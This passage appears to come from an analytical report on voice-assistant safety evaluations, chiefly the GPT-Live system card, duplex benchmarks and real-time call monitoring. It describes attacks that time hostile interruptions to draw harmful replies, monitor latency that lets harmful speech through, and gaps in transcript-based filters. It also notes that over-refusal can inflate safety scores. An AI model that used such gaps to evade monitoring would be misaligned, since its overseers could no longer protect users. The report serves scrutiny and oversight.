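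The model accepted the request in 22 of 38 conversations when it spoke and 24 when it wrote, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both rates are worrying because they are above half, and both can be measured from transcripts. But a transcript would not show that the model's voice was faster, lower and quieter in the last turn than in the first three.

Kim and colleagues interpret this as the voice becoming less warm. That is plausible, but the early turns were mostly requests for information and the last was a request for a relationship, so the voice may have changed only because the content did. Two listeners also agreed poorly when they rated 30 clips for warmth. The study shows that graders who read transcripts miss a measurable change in the voice, but it does not show how that change would affect someone in distress.

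### Interruptions and longer conversations

One of the four groups of tasks in Full-Duplex-Bench-v2 is about safety. Its talking examiner raises matters such as mental health, privacy, illegal activity and the protection of minors. Lin and colleagues report these safety scores, out of 5:

| System | Fast examiner | Slow examiner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 4.44 | 4.53 |
| Freeze-Omni | 3.94 | 4.27 |
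| Moshi | 3.67 | 3.51 |

The safety scores were mostly higher than those for handling corrections or keeping track of what the user meant. But an average over 11 kinds of risk can hide a rare, serious failure. A system that scored 5 in nine conversations and 1 in the tenth would average 4.6, higher than any system's score in the table.

In MTR-DuplexBench, Zhang and colleagues played voice models ten harmful requests in a row, with and without interruptions. Moshi refused about 91% of them in both conditions, and Freeze-Omni refused more than 99%. The test picks each request at random, so the simulated user never builds on an earlier answer. It also counts any reply without harmful content as a refusal. Moshi answered only 41.9% of ordinary questions correctly over ten rounds, so some of its refusals may have been confused answers.

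Ordinary interruptions made little difference in that test, but *DuplexJail* (Roh, Chandran and colleagues, 2026) found that the timing of a hostile interruption affects how often some full-duplex models give harmful replies.

### The GPT-Live system card

OpenAI released GPT-Live in July 2026 with a system card, a document that describes a model's safety tests and safeguards. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports two sets of tests that compare the new models with those behind Advanced Voice Mode.

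The first set uses real recordings from people who had agreed to share their conversations. OpenAI removed personal details and built each category around cases where Advanced Voice Mode was "not yet giving ideal responses". For the second set, OpenAI generated prompts from its safety policies and converted them to synthetic speech. These prompts cover rare and difficult situations that may hardly appear in the recordings. Higher scores mean safer responses.

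| Category | Real audio, Advanced | Real audio, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, Advanced | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
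| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

OpenAI doesn't define these scores in the card. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card, OpenAI used a score called "not_unsafe", for which a grading model checks whether a reply contains anything that its policies forbid. If the GPT-Live scores work the same way, the grader flagged 18% of GPT-Live-1's replies on emotional reliance, up from 12% for the older model. A model could also raise such a score by refusing more, and the card doesn't include a rate of needless refusals.

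The way OpenAI chose the recordings favours the new model. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of requests, independently of each other. If a tester collects only the requests that the old model failed, the old model will fail all of them, while the new one will still fail only about 10%. The bias here may be modest, because Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.88 or more in five of the six categories. A reply can be less than ideal without being unsafe, and OpenAI compared GPT-Live with the latest version of the older model, which may have improved since the recordings. But some of the rise from 0.74 to 0.97 on illicit behaviour could come from the selection.

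Selection can't explain the fall in emotional reliance, since it should have pushed the score the other way. OpenAI calls it a slight regression and notes that it isn't statistically significant, but without the number of recordings that tells readers little. If each model answered $n$ prompts and the two sets of results were independent, the 95% interval for the change would be roughly

$$-0.06 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.88(0.12)+0.82(0.18)}{n}}.$$

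With 100 prompts, the confidence interval for a six-point fall runs from a fall of 16 points to a gain of 4, so the result is compatible with no change or with a fall large enough to matter. A six-point fall would need about 270 prompts to be statistically significant.

On the synthetic test, by contrast, the emotional reliance score improved from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often more ambiguous, with longer histories and users who keep trying to steer the model. Emotional reliance tends to build up over time, so the test on real recordings probably measures it better. GPT-Live-1 mini, the version for free users, scored 0.78 on that test, the same as its predecessor. OpenAI's randomized study with MIT did not settle whether a more expressive voice makes people more dependent.

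### Why 0.82 is not a failure rate

OpenAI states that its scores are not "prevalence weighted", meaning that they don't reflect how often each kind of case comes up in real use. Let $h$ be the share of conversations that resemble the difficult test cases, $u$ the share of those that go wrong, and $w$ the share of all other conversations that go wrong. The failure rate in use is then

$$F = h\,u + (1-h)\,w.$$

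The emotional reliance test gives only $u$, the failure rate in conversations like those in the test, which is about 0.18. Suppose easier conversations never go wrong. If one conversation in 1,000 resembles the test, the overall failure rate is 0.018%. If one in 20 does, it is 0.9%, or 50 times higher. OpenAI says its monitoring lets it measure prevalence, so it could publish an estimate, but the card doesn't include one.

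OpenAI also doesn't specify whether the model received the real recordings as audio or only as transcripts. It writes that it transcribed the recordings, generated the model's response and evaluated that response. If the model received only transcripts, the test left out the frightened voice, the child and the people in the background. The model did receive audio in the synthetic test, but neither test's description mentions pauses, interruptions or the tone of the model's reply.

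OpenAI looked for risks specific to voice by having its own experts and outsiders try to provoke unsafe behaviour in several languages, with the live filters switched off. They began before the model had any safety training and ran two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. They tested childlike voices, impersonation, identifying people by voice, scams, and distorted audio. OpenAI reports that the later rounds confirmed its fixes but gives no counts or scores, so the card has figures only for risks that also exist in text.

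The card doesn't cover live video, which GPT-Live didn't support at launch. The developer version accepts neither images nor video, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*. Advanced accepts live video, but its scores in the card come from spoken requests. Independent tests have started to fill this gap. For example, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests wearable-camera assistants on the same video with the user's question either typed or spoken.

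### Inherited safeguards

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also tracks capabilities that could contribute to severe harm, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that, without delegation, neither GPT-Live model could plausibly reach the "High" level in any of these areas. With delegation, the assistant has access to a much stronger model, so OpenAI relies on that model's safeguards.

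This is a sensible starting point. If GPT-5.5 refuses to help with a weapon, adding a voice model shouldn't change that. But GPT-5.5 can assess only what GPT-Live passes to it. GPT-Live might detect from the audio that the user is a child, then send a written question that doesn't mention it. It might also drop a warning when it shortens a long answer to two spoken sentences. OpenAI ran its disallowed content tests with delegation switched on, so the tests may have caught such problems, but the card doesn't separately report failures that occur when information passes between the two models.

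The argument about cyberattacks also depended on GPT-Live's limits at launch, when it had few tools of its own and couldn't run code. OpenAI promised to reassess before adding more tools. Since September, outside developers have been able to connect GPT-Live-1 to their own tools, and OpenAI's announcement includes sample code that links it to Codex, the company's coding agent, with read-only access to files. When a developer picks another company's model, the assistant inherits that company's safeguards, and the July test results no longer apply to the combination. The September announcement includes no new safety results.

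OpenAI skipped its self-improvement tests because the GPT-Live models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking "across several intelligence evaluations". That is reasonable if GPT-5.5 has passed those tests, since a weaker model that delegates to it is unlikely to be much better at AI research than GPT-5.5 alone. But OpenAI doesn't name the evaluations or say whether the GPT-Live models could delegate during them. The reasoning would also need to be rechecked whenever the model they delegate to changes, as OpenAI says it will.

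### Monitoring during and after a call

A text service can check a whole reply before showing it, but a voice service that did so would lose its speed. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live's monitors check both sides of the conversation as it happens. They can steer or interrupt the reply, play a safety message, show support resources on screen, or end the call.

Some harmful speech may still get through first. If the monitor takes $m$ seconds to recognise a problem and the audio reaches the user $b$ seconds after the model produces it, the user hears

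$$\max(0,\; m-b)$$

seconds of it. With invented values of $m = 2$ and $b = 0.4$, that is 1.6 seconds, or about four words. Four words of an insult do limited damage, but four words can also be a dangerous dose. A longer delay would give the monitor more time and make the conversation slower.

The monitor's input also matters. Filters that work from transcripts have a major gap in detecting harmful sounds other than speech, according to *AudioGuard* (2026). A tester could look for such gaps with the method in *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), in which a model judges the same spoken dialogue from the audio, the transcript or both.

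False alarms are also a problem because dangerous conversations are presumably rare. If 100 out of a million conversations are dangerous, a monitor that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Showing a helpline number to 1,000 people who don't need it does little harm, but hanging up on them would be much worse, especially if some had called because they were upset.

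After a call, OpenAI can review conversations and act against accounts that repeatedly break its rules. OpenAI may also notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if there are signs of possible self-harm. Outsiders can't currently tell how well this works, and would need figures such as these:

| What OpenAI describes | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|
| Stepping in while the model speaks | How much harmful speech users hear first |
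| Ending high-risk calls | How many harmless calls it ends by mistake |
| Detecting abuse | How many harmful conversations turn up in a random sample that the monitors didn't flag |
| Measuring prevalence | The rates themselves, by language, age group and model version |

None of this would require publishing anyone's conversations, because an independent auditor could review a sample confidentially and release only the totals. Outsiders can already check one safeguard themselves. Since the end of July, OpenAI has added an inaudible watermark to supported GPT-Live audio, and anyone can use its public tool to test a recording for it.
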